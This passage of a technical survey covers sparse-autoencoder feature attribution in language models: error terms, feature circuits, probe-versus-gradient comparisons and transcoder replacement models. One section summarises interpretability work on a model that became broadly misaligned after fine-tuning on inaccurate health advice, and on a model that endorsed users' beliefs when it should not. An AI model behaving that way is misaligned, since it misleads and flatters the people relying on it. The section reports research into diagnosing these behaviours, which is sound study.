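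In tests on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change. The curvature of the full network was 2 to 66 times that of the individual component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the component's curvature alone produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Zhang and Wang's full-network correction, applied in five steps, cut the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task on that model.

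The correction assumes smooth functions. In the bird example, the second derivative is zero at the photograph, so the score is 0 and gives no warning that the estimate is off by 0.1. Zhang and Wang also tested components such as attention heads, and left the extra curvature from an SAE's encoder to future work. That curvature affects links from one feature to another, but it doesn't affect a feature's influence on the output if the error terms are kept, because no encoder lies between the feature and the output.

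Even when the effect of each feature is measured accurately, the effects may not add up when features are combined. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) steered several features at once on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, and tried to predict which combinations would have the largest effects. Summing the single-feature effects gave a rank fidelity of 0.59, compared with 0.78 when the prediction included interactions between pairs. Better reconstruction didn't seem to help, since across six SAEs on another model, reconstruction error was almost unrelated to how often predictions for combined features had the wrong sign.

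### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues used these estimates to find circuits, small groups of features that account for a behaviour. They studied Pythia-70M, using SAEs they trained themselves, and Gemma-2-2B, using public ones. Their four agreement tasks ranged from simple cases ("The parents are") to ones with a distracting phrase between the subject and the verb ("The athlete that the managers like does"). They treated every feature and error term as a node, averaged its estimated effect over many sentences, and kept the nodes whose effect exceeded a threshold.

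They tested each circuit $C$ on new sentences, by setting every node outside it to its average value and measuring the mean output $m(C)$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node averaged. A second test, completeness, removes the circuit and keeps everything else. The score should then be close to 0, since any remaining performance must come from nodes outside the circuit.

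In Gemma-2-2B, as in Pythia, explaining the model's performance took far fewer features than neurons. About 500 feature nodes explained most of Gemma's performance, while about 50,000 neurons explained only half. Removing a few feature nodes destroyed performance on the task, even with all the error terms left in place. The same damage required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. The scores exclude the first third of each model because early nodes respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words.

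The node counts make the features look better than they are, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. An error term counts as one node but is a whole vector, with as many entries as the layer has dimensions. When they removed the residual-stream error terms from the circuits, performance fell severely, and adding more features could not restore it. Removing the error terms for attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less.

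The SAE evaluations for Pythia show the same pattern. Replacing a residual-stream activation with its reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.24 to 0.58, compared with 0.06 to 0.15 for MLP outputs and 0.01 to 0.05 for attention outputs. The largest rise came from an SAE that explained 96% of the variance.

Marks and colleagues also chose smaller circuits for subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, because people must read a circuit's nodes to see how it works. In both models, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others detect where the clause begins and ends. At the end of the clause, attention moves information about the subject's number to the last position, where further features promote the matching verb. This algorithm is plausible, but the circuits had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma and a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most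 of the models' performance on the task depended on nodes outside the circuits.

### What the error term contains

Leaving the SAE error unexplained would matter little if it were random noise. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether it is noise by using a linear map to predict the error from the activation, with SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map explained 15–72% of the variance in the error vector and 70–95% of the variance in its size, whereas random noise would be unpredictable. The predicted error pointed in a substantially different direction from the activation, so the errors were not just a uniform shrinking of it.

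Larger SAEs mostly had high reconstruction error on the same tokens as smaller ones. As the SAEs grew, the predictable part of the error shrank, while in the middle layers the unpredictable part stayed roughly constant at a given sparsity. Engels and colleagues suggest that the predictable part includes features the SAE has not yet learned and that a larger dictionary may not capture the rest. Both parts increased prediction loss roughly in proportion to their size.

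*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the idea that some of an SAE's error consists of features the SAE didn't learn. On clinical text, general-purpose SAEs for Gemma-2-9b had larger and more linearly predictable errors than SAEs trained on that kind of text.

Engels and colleagues also describe a dispute about how harmful the errors are. In an early experiment, SAE reconstructions raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size. In follow-up experiments, the difference disappeared when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. SAE errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as a change in real content, which is still a reason to account for them.

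An attribution chart should therefore include a bar for the error term, estimated as $\nabla G(h) \cdot \varepsilon$ for a baseline of zero. A short bar doesn't prove that the error is unimportant. If the error contains one unlearned feature that contributes +0.5 and another that contributes −0.5, the bar has zero height.

### Removing gender from a classifier

Marks and colleagues' most practical test of sparse feature circuits was an editing method they call SHIFT. They trained a linear classifier on a language model's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. They computed a circuit for the classifier, read the examples that most activated each feature, and ablated the features that seemed irrelevant to profession. They could then retrain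 the classifier on the same biased data with those features ablated.

The table gives accuracy on a balanced set of male and female professors and nurses. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
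| Random features ablated | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

After retraining, SHIFT matched a classifier trained on balanced data, though SHIFT itself used no such data. This is good evidence that the attributions found features the classifier relied on, because the edits changed its behaviour as expected from the feature names. It is weaker evidence that people judged well which features to remove, because they removed 55 of the 67 features in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's, so removing the whole circuit would have been nearly the same edit. The random control drew from all SAE features, but drawing only from the circuit would have tested these judgements more directly.

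### Ranking features by attribution or by activation

Analysts often look at the most active features first because they can read activations without extra computation. But an active feature may have no effect on the output. Two experiments compared ranking features by activation with ranking them by attribution.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, studied an OpenAI model that its developers had fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and that had become harmful on other subjects too. Their team's earlier method compared activations before and after fine-tuning. The new one needs only the misaligned model. They collected 35 pairs of responses, one misaligned and one acceptable, with each pair answering the same prompt. For feature $i$ at token $t$, they computed

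$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big),$$

where $a_t$ is the activation, $\bar{a}$ is its average over many prompts, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss on the response. This is attribution patching with a mean baseline. They averaged over tokens, subtracted the acceptable response's value from the misaligned one's, and kept the 100 features with the largest differences.

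The formula skips the SAE's encoder and projects the full activation onto the feature's direction. This omits no error term, but the projection isn't the feature's activation. On the goldfinch photograph, the long-beak feature is inactive, yet the projection onto its direction is 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.1. An inactive feature can therefore receive a nonzero attribution.

To check the ranking, they steered the misaligned model away from each feature and a separate, well-behaved model towards it, and had GPT-5 grade the responses. The top 100 features by attribution included more that changed the amount of misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference, and the average change was larger. Both results held in a second study, which used 148 pairs of responses from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

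The feature that came first in both studies was active on heated political argument, and Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative". Steering towards it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other feature on either list.

The activation ranking compared two models, while the attribution ranking compared two responses from one model, so some of the improvement may come from the paired responses rather than the gradient. Steering is also an indirect check because, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain, it shows which features can cause a response, while attribution estimates which features did.

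In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison. They compared their method, GradSAE, which ranks features by gradient times activation, with ranking by activation alone on the same inputs. The inputs were questions about short passages, and Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered all of the questions correctly. About 103 features were active per question. They set the top-ranked features to zero and counted how many answers remained exactly right.

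| Features set to zero | Ranked by activation | Ranked by GradSAE |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| Top 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| Top 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Top half | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Zeroing the bottom half of the features in either ranking left about 98% of answers correct. The top halves of the two rankings shared only 18% of their features. For different questions about the same passage, the activation rankings shared 90% of their top half and the GradSAE rankings shared 50%, which suggests that the activations mostly reflected the passage. GradSAE's advantage was larger in later layers. At layer 31, zeroing its top half left 6.5% of answers correct, compared with 69.5% for the activation ranking.

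Steering worked much less well. Shu and colleagues replaced a question's top features with those from another question about the same passage, hoping the model would give the second question's answer. This succeeded at most 8.0% of the time with GradSAE and at most 4.6% with activations.

GradSAE drops the error term. Shu and colleagues call the reconstruction lossless, which is not true of SAEs in general. Dropping the error may not have mattered much on the questions they tested, since every answer stayed correct when they zeroed only the lowest-ranked feature. But their gradients and interventions still apply to a model that runs on reconstructed activations.

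### Links between features

A list of influential features leaves open how one leads to another. To show this, analysts attach SAEs to several layers and estimate the effect of each earlier feature on each later one. Li writes the strength of the link from feature $i$ to feature $j$ in the next SAE as

$$W_{ji} = e_j^\top J\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction the first feature adds, $e_j$ is the direction the second feature's encoder reads, and $J$ is the Jacobian of the layers in between, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. If nothing but the residual stream lay between the two SAEs, $J$ would be the identity and the link would be the same for every input. For an MLP with weights $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$, activation function $\sigma$ and a residual connection around it,

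$$J = I + W_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_{\text{in}} h)\big)\,W_{\text{in}}.$$

The middle factor depends on which neurons are on, so the link depends on the input.

Suppose the MLP in the bird network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ and a later "goldfinch" feature takes the result as input. On the goldfinch photograph, the strength of the link from yellow belly to goldfinch is 1. On a bird with $h$ = (0.9, 0), the belly feature is just as active, but the link is 0 because the neuron is off without a crown. The average link, 0.5, is wrong for both birds. An analyst must therefore recompute every link for each input, and even then can't tell from the 0 that adding a crown would turn the link on.

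The error term complicates these links too. When a TopK feature jumps from zero while $h$ barely changes, the error term must change in the opposite direction to compensate. This helps explain why Li found that better predictions of the next SAE's features gave worse predictions of the output. The features that entered or left the TopK selection added up to a larger change than the actual change in the model's activation.

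A replication on GPT-2 small shows that such links can be hard to interpret. In a post on the forum LessWrong, David describes applying the method of Marks and colleagues to five prompts, to explain the model's next token from a single forward pass. The most influential feature matched the model's top prediction for only two of the five. It promoted closing parentheses on "Copyright (C" and "question" on "To be or not to be, that is the". On "Make America Great", where the model gave "Again" a probability of 95%, it promoted capitalised transition words.

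The links explained even less. For both successful prompts, the strongest upstream influences were two features with no clear meaning and one for casual exclamations, and at least two of the three were the same for both prompts. David concludes that local approximations from ordinary SAEs can't be combined into a full explanation.

One top feature from each of five prompts is weak evidence for such a general conclusion. Many features usually contribute to a next-token prediction, and for "The biggest name in basketball is Michael", a top feature that promotes surnames following "Michael" is a reasonable partial cause of "Jordan". In the agreement experiments, Marks and colleagues also compared sentences that differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, which cancels features that matter equally to both. David used single prompts without such a contrast, so generic features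 could rank highly on every prompt, which would fit the repeated upstream features.

A contrast can remove generic features from the ranking, but the links through each MLP still change with the input. To avoid that, the analyst has to replace the MLP, for example with a transcoder, and is then no longer explaining a computation that the original model runs.

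## Do feature attributions predict what interventions do?

Two studies from October 2026 tested attributions over SAE features against ablation and steering. Xie and Al-Moubayed found that attributions predicted the effects of interventions poorly. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, found that attributions correctly predicted the direction of an ablation's effect more than 90% of the time. Both findings can be right because the teams attributed different functions. Xie and Al-Moubayed computed attributions for a probe but intervened on the language model, whereas Guo and colleagues took derivatives of the language model itself.

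### Explaining a probe and testing GPT-2

The linear probe described earlier used GPT-2 Small's SAE features at the last token to predict whether a film review was positive. SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input all agree on a linear probe, so Xie and Al-Moubayed also trained a nonlinear one, a small neural network that used 116 of the features and was right 73.5% of the time.

They averaged each feature's attribution over 2,000 held-out sentences, then steered the feature inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful". "Importance" in the table is the rank correlation between the sizes of the attributions and the sizes of the changes. "Direction" is the same correlation with the signs kept. Asterisks mark results that stayed significant after correction for multiple tests.

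| Probe | Score given to each feature | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Any of the three tools | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | The probe's own weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

The importance correlations are real but weak, and the tools did not predict the direction of the interventions' effects. When Xie and Al-Moubayed tested random sets of 20 features instead of all 116, no result remained significant after correction across ten draws.

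The tools agreed with one another much better than they agreed with GPT-2. On the network probe, the rank correlation was 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times input. This agreement doesn't show that the ranking is right for GPT-2, because all three tools explain the same probe. If the probe differs from GPT-2, they will all be wrong in the same way.

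The failure on direction has a more mundane cause, at least for the linear probe. If feature $j$ has weight $w_j$, its average attribution is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{z}_j^{\text{explained}} - \bar{z}_j^{\text{background}}),$$

where the first mean is over the 2,000 explained sentences and the second is over the 100 sentences that set the baseline. Both are random samples from the same dataset, so the expected difference is zero. Suppose the belly score has a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.52 in the explained photographs. If its mean is 0.50 in the background sample, the average attribution is +0.04, but with another sample whose mean is 0.54, it is −0.04. The sign is therefore mostly sampling noise. The probe's weights don't have this problem, and their signs did help to predict direction.

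### Attributions for one sentence and for the whole dataset

Attributions for a single sentence don't cancel out in this way. On 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed compared these attributions with the averages, this time using ablation. For each sentence, they took the top 20 features by that sentence's own attributions and the top 20 by the averages.

On the linear probe, the sentence's own attributions first seemed far better at predicting importance, with a mean correlation of 0.414 against −0.269 for the averages. But many features that rank highly on average are inactive in any given sentence, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing. The sentence's own attributions already reflect which features are active. Keeping only the active features removed the advantage:

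| Probe | Importance, own sentence | Importance, average | Direction, own sentence | Direction, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Network | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, as expected from the formula above. But the sentence-level correlations for direction are only 0.09 to 0.14. Most of the gap comes from the strongly negative correlations of the averages, whose signs depend on one background sample shared by all 100 sentences. A different background sample might give a much smaller gap.

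### Inserted and deleted words

A poor correlation could mean that the attributions are wrong or that the test is too insensitive to show that they are right. To find out which, Xie and Al-Moubayed made 100 pairs of sentences for each of two edits that change sentiment in a known way. One edit deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, and the other added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. The relative probability GPT-2 gave the two test words moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions and 70% of the insertions.

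Xie and Al-Moubayed then tested whether attribution ranked the features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen ones. The measure, AUROC, is the probability that a changed feature outranks a random one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, and warn against treating a null ablation result as proof that no feature carries the effect.

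The design may also have favoured insertions. The probes use activations only at the last token, and an added clause puts the sentiment word beside it, while a deleted word may have been much earlier. The attributions are also for the edited sentence, in which a deleted word's feature may already be off. The dataset averages, which are the same for every sentence, also scored 0.792 on insertions, so that score doesn't show that attribution captured what was particular to each sentence.

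The study covers one small model, one SAE and one task. Its readout is narrow, since a feature could affect how GPT-2 handles sentiment without changing its preference between those two words. The interventions also left out the error term. Xie and Al-Moubayed compared each edited run with an unedited reconstruction, but a feature's effect at the reconstructed activation can differ from its effect at the true one. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes edits that avoid this problem by keeping the error term.

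### What natural inputs can't reveal

Analysts often choose features to steer or ablate because their activations correlate with some behaviour. Guo and colleagues proved that this kind of evidence doesn't, in general, determine what an intervention will do.

Suppose the two neurons in the bird network have equal values, $h_1 = h_2$, on every photograph. A network that computes $h_1 + h_2$ and one that computes $2h_2$ then give the same output on each one. But lowering $h_1$ by 0.8 reduces the first network's output by 0.8 and doesn't affect the second's. No correlation, probe or significance test on these photographs can distinguish the networks, because their activations and outputs are identical.

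For the general version, let $H$ be the activations, $F(H)$ the output and $\Delta(H)$ the change that an intervention makes to the activations. The first-order effect of the intervention, averaged over inputs, is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Guo and colleagues call this the intervention attribution, and attribution patching computes it with one backward pass per prompt. Let $V$ be the set of directions that can be built from differences between naturally occurring activations. Choose a vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and a natural activation $x_1$, and define

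$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top(x - x_1).$$

The added term is zero on every natural input, so $F_\zeta$ and $F$ produce the same data. But the gradient of $F_\zeta$ is the gradient of $F$ plus $\zeta$ everywhere, so the intervention attribution for $F_\zeta$ is $\alpha + \bar{u}^\top\zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. If $\bar{u}$ is not in $V$, this attribution can take any real value, depending on $\zeta$. In the bird example, $V$ is the line $h_1 = h_2$, and $\zeta = (-1, 1)$ turns $h_1 + h_2$ into $2h_2$.

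The proof treats every such $F_\zeta$ as a possible model. Someone with the network's weights knows which of these functions the network computes and can compute its gradient, so the result limits what correlations can show but not what gradients can.

The condition was easy to meet in the experiments. Guo and colleagues grouped prompts by task, answer and length, and no test group had more than eleven prompts. The differences within a group therefore spanned at most ten of the thousands of dimensions. In the median case, over 99.9% of a steering edit's length lay outside the dimensions spanned. More prompts would span more dimensions, so this figure describes these samples and not natural text in general.

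### Three sources of disagreement

A correlation is not in units of the model's output, so Guo and colleagues used a linear probe to convert it into a prediction. They regressed the model's output on a feature's score $S$, which gave a slope $\beta$. If an intervention changes the score by $m$ on average, the predicted change in output is $\rho = m\beta$.

Let $\gamma$ be the average gradient of the output, and let

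$$v = m\,\frac{\mathrm{cov}(H, S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)}$$

describe how all the activations tend to move when the score moves by $m$ in natural data. The gap between the probe's prediction and the intervention attribution then splits into three parts:

$$\rho - \alpha = (\rho - v^\top\gamma) + (v^\top\gamma - \bar{u}^\top\gamma) + (\bar{u}^\top\gamma - \alpha).$$

The equation is exact because the middle terms cancel.

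- The first part, the Stein residual, is the difference between a slope fitted across many inputs and the average slope at each input. It is zero if the output is a linear function of the activations.
- The second, the omitted-variable term, arises because the score moves together with other activations in natural data, while the edit moves only some of them.
- The third arises when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together. Ablation can produce it, since it makes a larger edit where a feature is more active, but steering by a fixed amount can't.

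Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column adds the true average effect of the edit, which follows directly from each function.

| Source of the gap | Natural inputs | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | $x$ is −1 or 1 | $x^3$ | Add 1 to $x$ | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | $x_1 = x_2$ | $x_2$ | Add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
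| Varying edit | $x$ is 0 or 2 | $x^2/4$ | Set $x$ to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The second row shows the belly-and-crown problem again. In the third, the probe is exactly right and the attribution is twice the actual effect, because a first-order estimate ignores curvature between 2 and 0. So the probe is not always wrong when $\rho$ and $\alpha$ differ, and we can only tell which prediction is better by running the intervention.

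### Derivatives of the language model itself

Guo and colleagues ran those interventions on four language models, each with one SAE. The eleven tasks included naming capitals, giving antonyms and subtracting two-digit numbers, and the output was the log-probability of the correct answer. The researchers kept the error term in every edit and chose most of the features with FDFI, a statistical measure of feature importance that allows for correlated features.

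For steering by one unit, the table's second column gives the median size of the attribution as a share of the probe's slope. The other columns compare predictions with the actual effects of ablating single features.

| Model | Attribution ÷ slope | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation, gradient | Correlation, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
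| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The gradient was much better on every model, although its correlations on the two Gemma models leave a good deal unexplained.

A prediction of no change counts as a wrong sign, so the probe's 17–35% doesn't mean that it did worse than guessing. The probe used only the last token, and many features were active only at earlier ones. For about a third of the features tested on GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the probe predicted almost no change even though the attribution was not negligible. Probes that averaged over all positions nearly eliminated this problem, but they still overstated the effects, and their predictions had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16–54% of cases.

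In a separate test, Guo and colleagues took the ten features per task with the largest probe slopes and steered each by a very small amount. The attribution had the right sign for all 380 combinations of feature and task, while the probe slope was typically 130 to 400 times too large. This was an easy test for the attribution because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent, and a derivative should predict the effect of a step that small. The ablations are a harder test because they remove the whole feature.

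The difference also affects which features an analyst would choose. Given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that FDFI ranked first raised this to 0.353, while ablating the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both changes closely. Guo and colleagues picked this case as an illustration, but they also compared sets of up to ten features on held-out prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, ablating the set chosen by attribution had a larger average effect than ablating sets chosen by correlation, rank test or probe slope. It also had a larger average effect than ablating FDFI's set in 23 of the 28, though that difference could be due to the particular tasks.

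Predictions from probes did badly in this study, as they did in Xie and Al-Moubayed's. This happened even though Guo and colleagues trained their probes to predict the same output that the interventions changed, whereas Xie and Al-Moubayed trained their GPT-2 probes on film review labels. An obvious next experiment would be to differentiate GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful", instead of the probe's output, with respect to the same 116 features. If those attributions predicted the effects of steering well, most of the original failure would be due to explaining the probe instead of GPT-2. If they also predicted poorly, the SAE, the readout or the size of the steps would be more likely causes.

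### Where the first-order estimate fails

A derivative predicts the effect of an edit less reliably as the edit grows. Guo and colleagues steered features by multiples of each feature's largest activation on the test prompts. They counted an estimate as broken when the measured response per unit of steering differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size. For the features that FDFI selected, the estimate broke in 4–24% of cases, depending on the model, when they steered by one times the largest activation, and in 65–74% when they steered by five times.

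The ranking of features deteriorated sooner. When the step was one standard deviation of the feature's score, attribution identified the feature with the largest response in all 28 combinations of model and task. It did so in 16 combinations when the step was one maximum activation, in 10 at two and in 5 at five, compared with about 3 expected by chance. Attribution is therefore a good way to choose which feature to steer only when the step is small.

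Steering in one direction could be less predictable than these figures suggest. The response was measured as the difference between the outputs after equal positive and negative steps, divided by twice the step size, which cancels some of the curvature. For example, if the output is $x^2$, the derivative at $x = 1$ is 2. Steps of +1 and −1 give outputs of 4 and 0, so the measured response is also 2, but the positive step alone raises the output by 3.

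### Whether SAE features locate causes better than neurons

Accurate attributions are of limited use if the features are poor places to intervene. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared different units on a shared two-part benchmark.

The first part scores methods for finding circuits made of connections between attention heads and MLP layers, not SAE features. Attribution patching with integrated gradients did best overall, which supports taking derivatives of the original model. The score is the gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's, averaged over circuit sizes, so 0 is ideal. One task is to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". On this task with GPT-2, integrated gradients scored 0.03 and random circuits 0.75.

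Measuring each connection's effect exactly did not always give better results. On Qwen-2.5, exact measurement scored 0.49 on the same task and integrated gradients scored 0.02, where lower is better. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for the exact method because it is slow. They also point out that the effects of removing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together.

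The second part tests whether a method can find a known variable inside a model. A simple addition algorithm carries a one from the units column for "17 + 25" but not for "30 + 47". If certain features hold the carry, copying their values from the second problem into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

Mueller and colleagues trained a mask to select the best SAE features for each variable, and did the same with the ordinary dimensions of the activation vector. They call these dimensions "neurons", although they are not the MLP neurons that other studies use. A third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), learned new directions for each variable. The simplest comparison swapped the entire vector. These are the scores for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers:

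| Variable | DAS | Ordinary dimensions | SAE features | Entire vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the answer, simple questions | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| Position of the answer, science questions | 74 | 69 | 55 | 47 |
| Continent of a city | 75 | 68 | 64 | 53 |
| Country of a city | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carried one in addition | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

SAE features did worse than ordinary dimensions on every variable here, and they never had the higher average on Gemma-2 2B either. The difference was often smaller in the best single layer, and on Gemma SAE features were ahead by a point for a city's continent and language. DAS's lead over SAEs is unsurprising, because DAS learned its directions from examples of the variable. The comparison with ordinary dimensions is stronger evidence against SAE features, because both methods used the same kind of mask and the same supervision.

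Later entries to the benchmark widened the lead of supervised methods. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that a nonlinear extension of DAS raised the Llama score for a city's country from 58 to 70. No team entered a better SAE method. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method may learn to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the model. Its swaps would succeed even if the model had never used that variable, so a high score does not prove that the method found the right location.

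Similarly, Arora and colleagues found that circuits of MLP neurons performed as well as SAE circuits of the same size. Neurons and SAE features may also be less distinct than this comparison suggests. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained two SAEs on the same MLP layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starts. Only 4.4% of the features closely matched a single neuron, but 76% of the features that appeared in both SAEs did.

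SAEs can still be useful for attribution because they can suggest variables that nobody has listed. For example, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to find a "provocative" feature in a misaligned model. The benchmark doesn't test this use, since its variables are ones that researchers had already thought of. If someone knows what to look for and has labelled examples, a supervised method is the better choice.

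## Replacement models and attribution graphs

The connections between SAE features vary with the input because the original model's MLP layers lie between them. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer, and its features connect to later features through fixed weights.

### How transcoders make links linear

Dunefsky and colleagues train a transcoder by minimising

$$\|\mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1,$$

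which rewards it for matching the layer's output with few active features. When feature $s$ has activation $z_s$, it adds $z_s d_s$ to the residual stream, where $d_s$ is its decoder direction. A later feature $t$ takes the dot product of its encoder direction $e_t$ with the residual stream. The residual stream is a running total, so the part of the dot product that comes from $s$ at the same token is

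$$z_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t).$$

Only $z_s$ depends on the input, because the MLP's Jacobian has dropped out of the link.

In the bird network, the link from the yellow-belly feature to the later "goldfinch" feature was 1 on the goldfinch and 0 on a bird without a black crown. Suppose a transcoder feature computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - 1)$ in place of the MLP. The link from the yellow-belly feature to the transcoder feature is then 1 for both birds, and so is the link from the transcoder feature to "goldfinch". Only the transcoder feature's activation differs between the birds. It is 0.7 for the goldfinch and 0 for the other bird.

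Analysts can compute the fixed part of a link from the weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder direction of one early GPT-2 feature by every token embedding, the vector that represents a token at the model's input. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

Attention heads move information between tokens. The same method can trace a feature's contribution through them if the analyst fixes the attention weights at their values for the current input. The contribution is then still linear, but it applies only to that input.

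### The cross-layer transcoder

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this approach at the AI company Anthropic. They studied an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) has features at every layer, and each feature contributes to the MLP output of its own layer and all later ones. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^\ell$ is the output of the original MLP there, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

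$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Training covers all layers together and minimises

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\!\big(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big),$$

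where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ into one. The function tanh levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the strongly active features. Multiplying by the decoder's length prevents a feature from avoiding the penalty by having tiny activations and a huge decoder.

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

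Cross-layer features make explanations shorter. Language models often amplify the same information in one layer after another, and per-layer transcoders need a new feature each time. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer explanation included a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reduced this path to features in layer 1. However, the CLT does not keep the original model's causal structure, so it may reach the same output by a different mechanism.

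### The full replacement model

To build the full replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues run the original model with every MLP output replaced by the CLT's reconstruction. The attention layers run as usual. After the first replaced layer, the features are computed from activations that already contain reconstruction errors. The CLT was not trained on such inputs, so errors can grow from layer to layer.

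With the largest CLT, the full replacement of the 18-layer model agreed with the original on the most probable next token in about 50% of test cases. These came from the Pile, a public collection of text, with its books removed. Ameisen and colleagues sampled passages at random, then kept only those where the original predicted the next token correctly but with a probability below 80%, to exclude "boring" tokens.

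The 50% is therefore the agreement rate on the selected tokens, not on ordinary text. The selection removed near-certain tokens, on which the two models would probably agree, and tokens that the original model got wrong, on which agreement might be lower. Still, in about half of the selected cases the full replacement model makes a different prediction from the original, so explaining its output would mean explaining the wrong token.

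### The local replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues therefore compute attributions on a local replacement model, which they build separately for each prompt. It differs from the full one in three ways:

| Part of the model | Full replacement | Local replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | Computed afresh | Copied from the original's run on the prompt |
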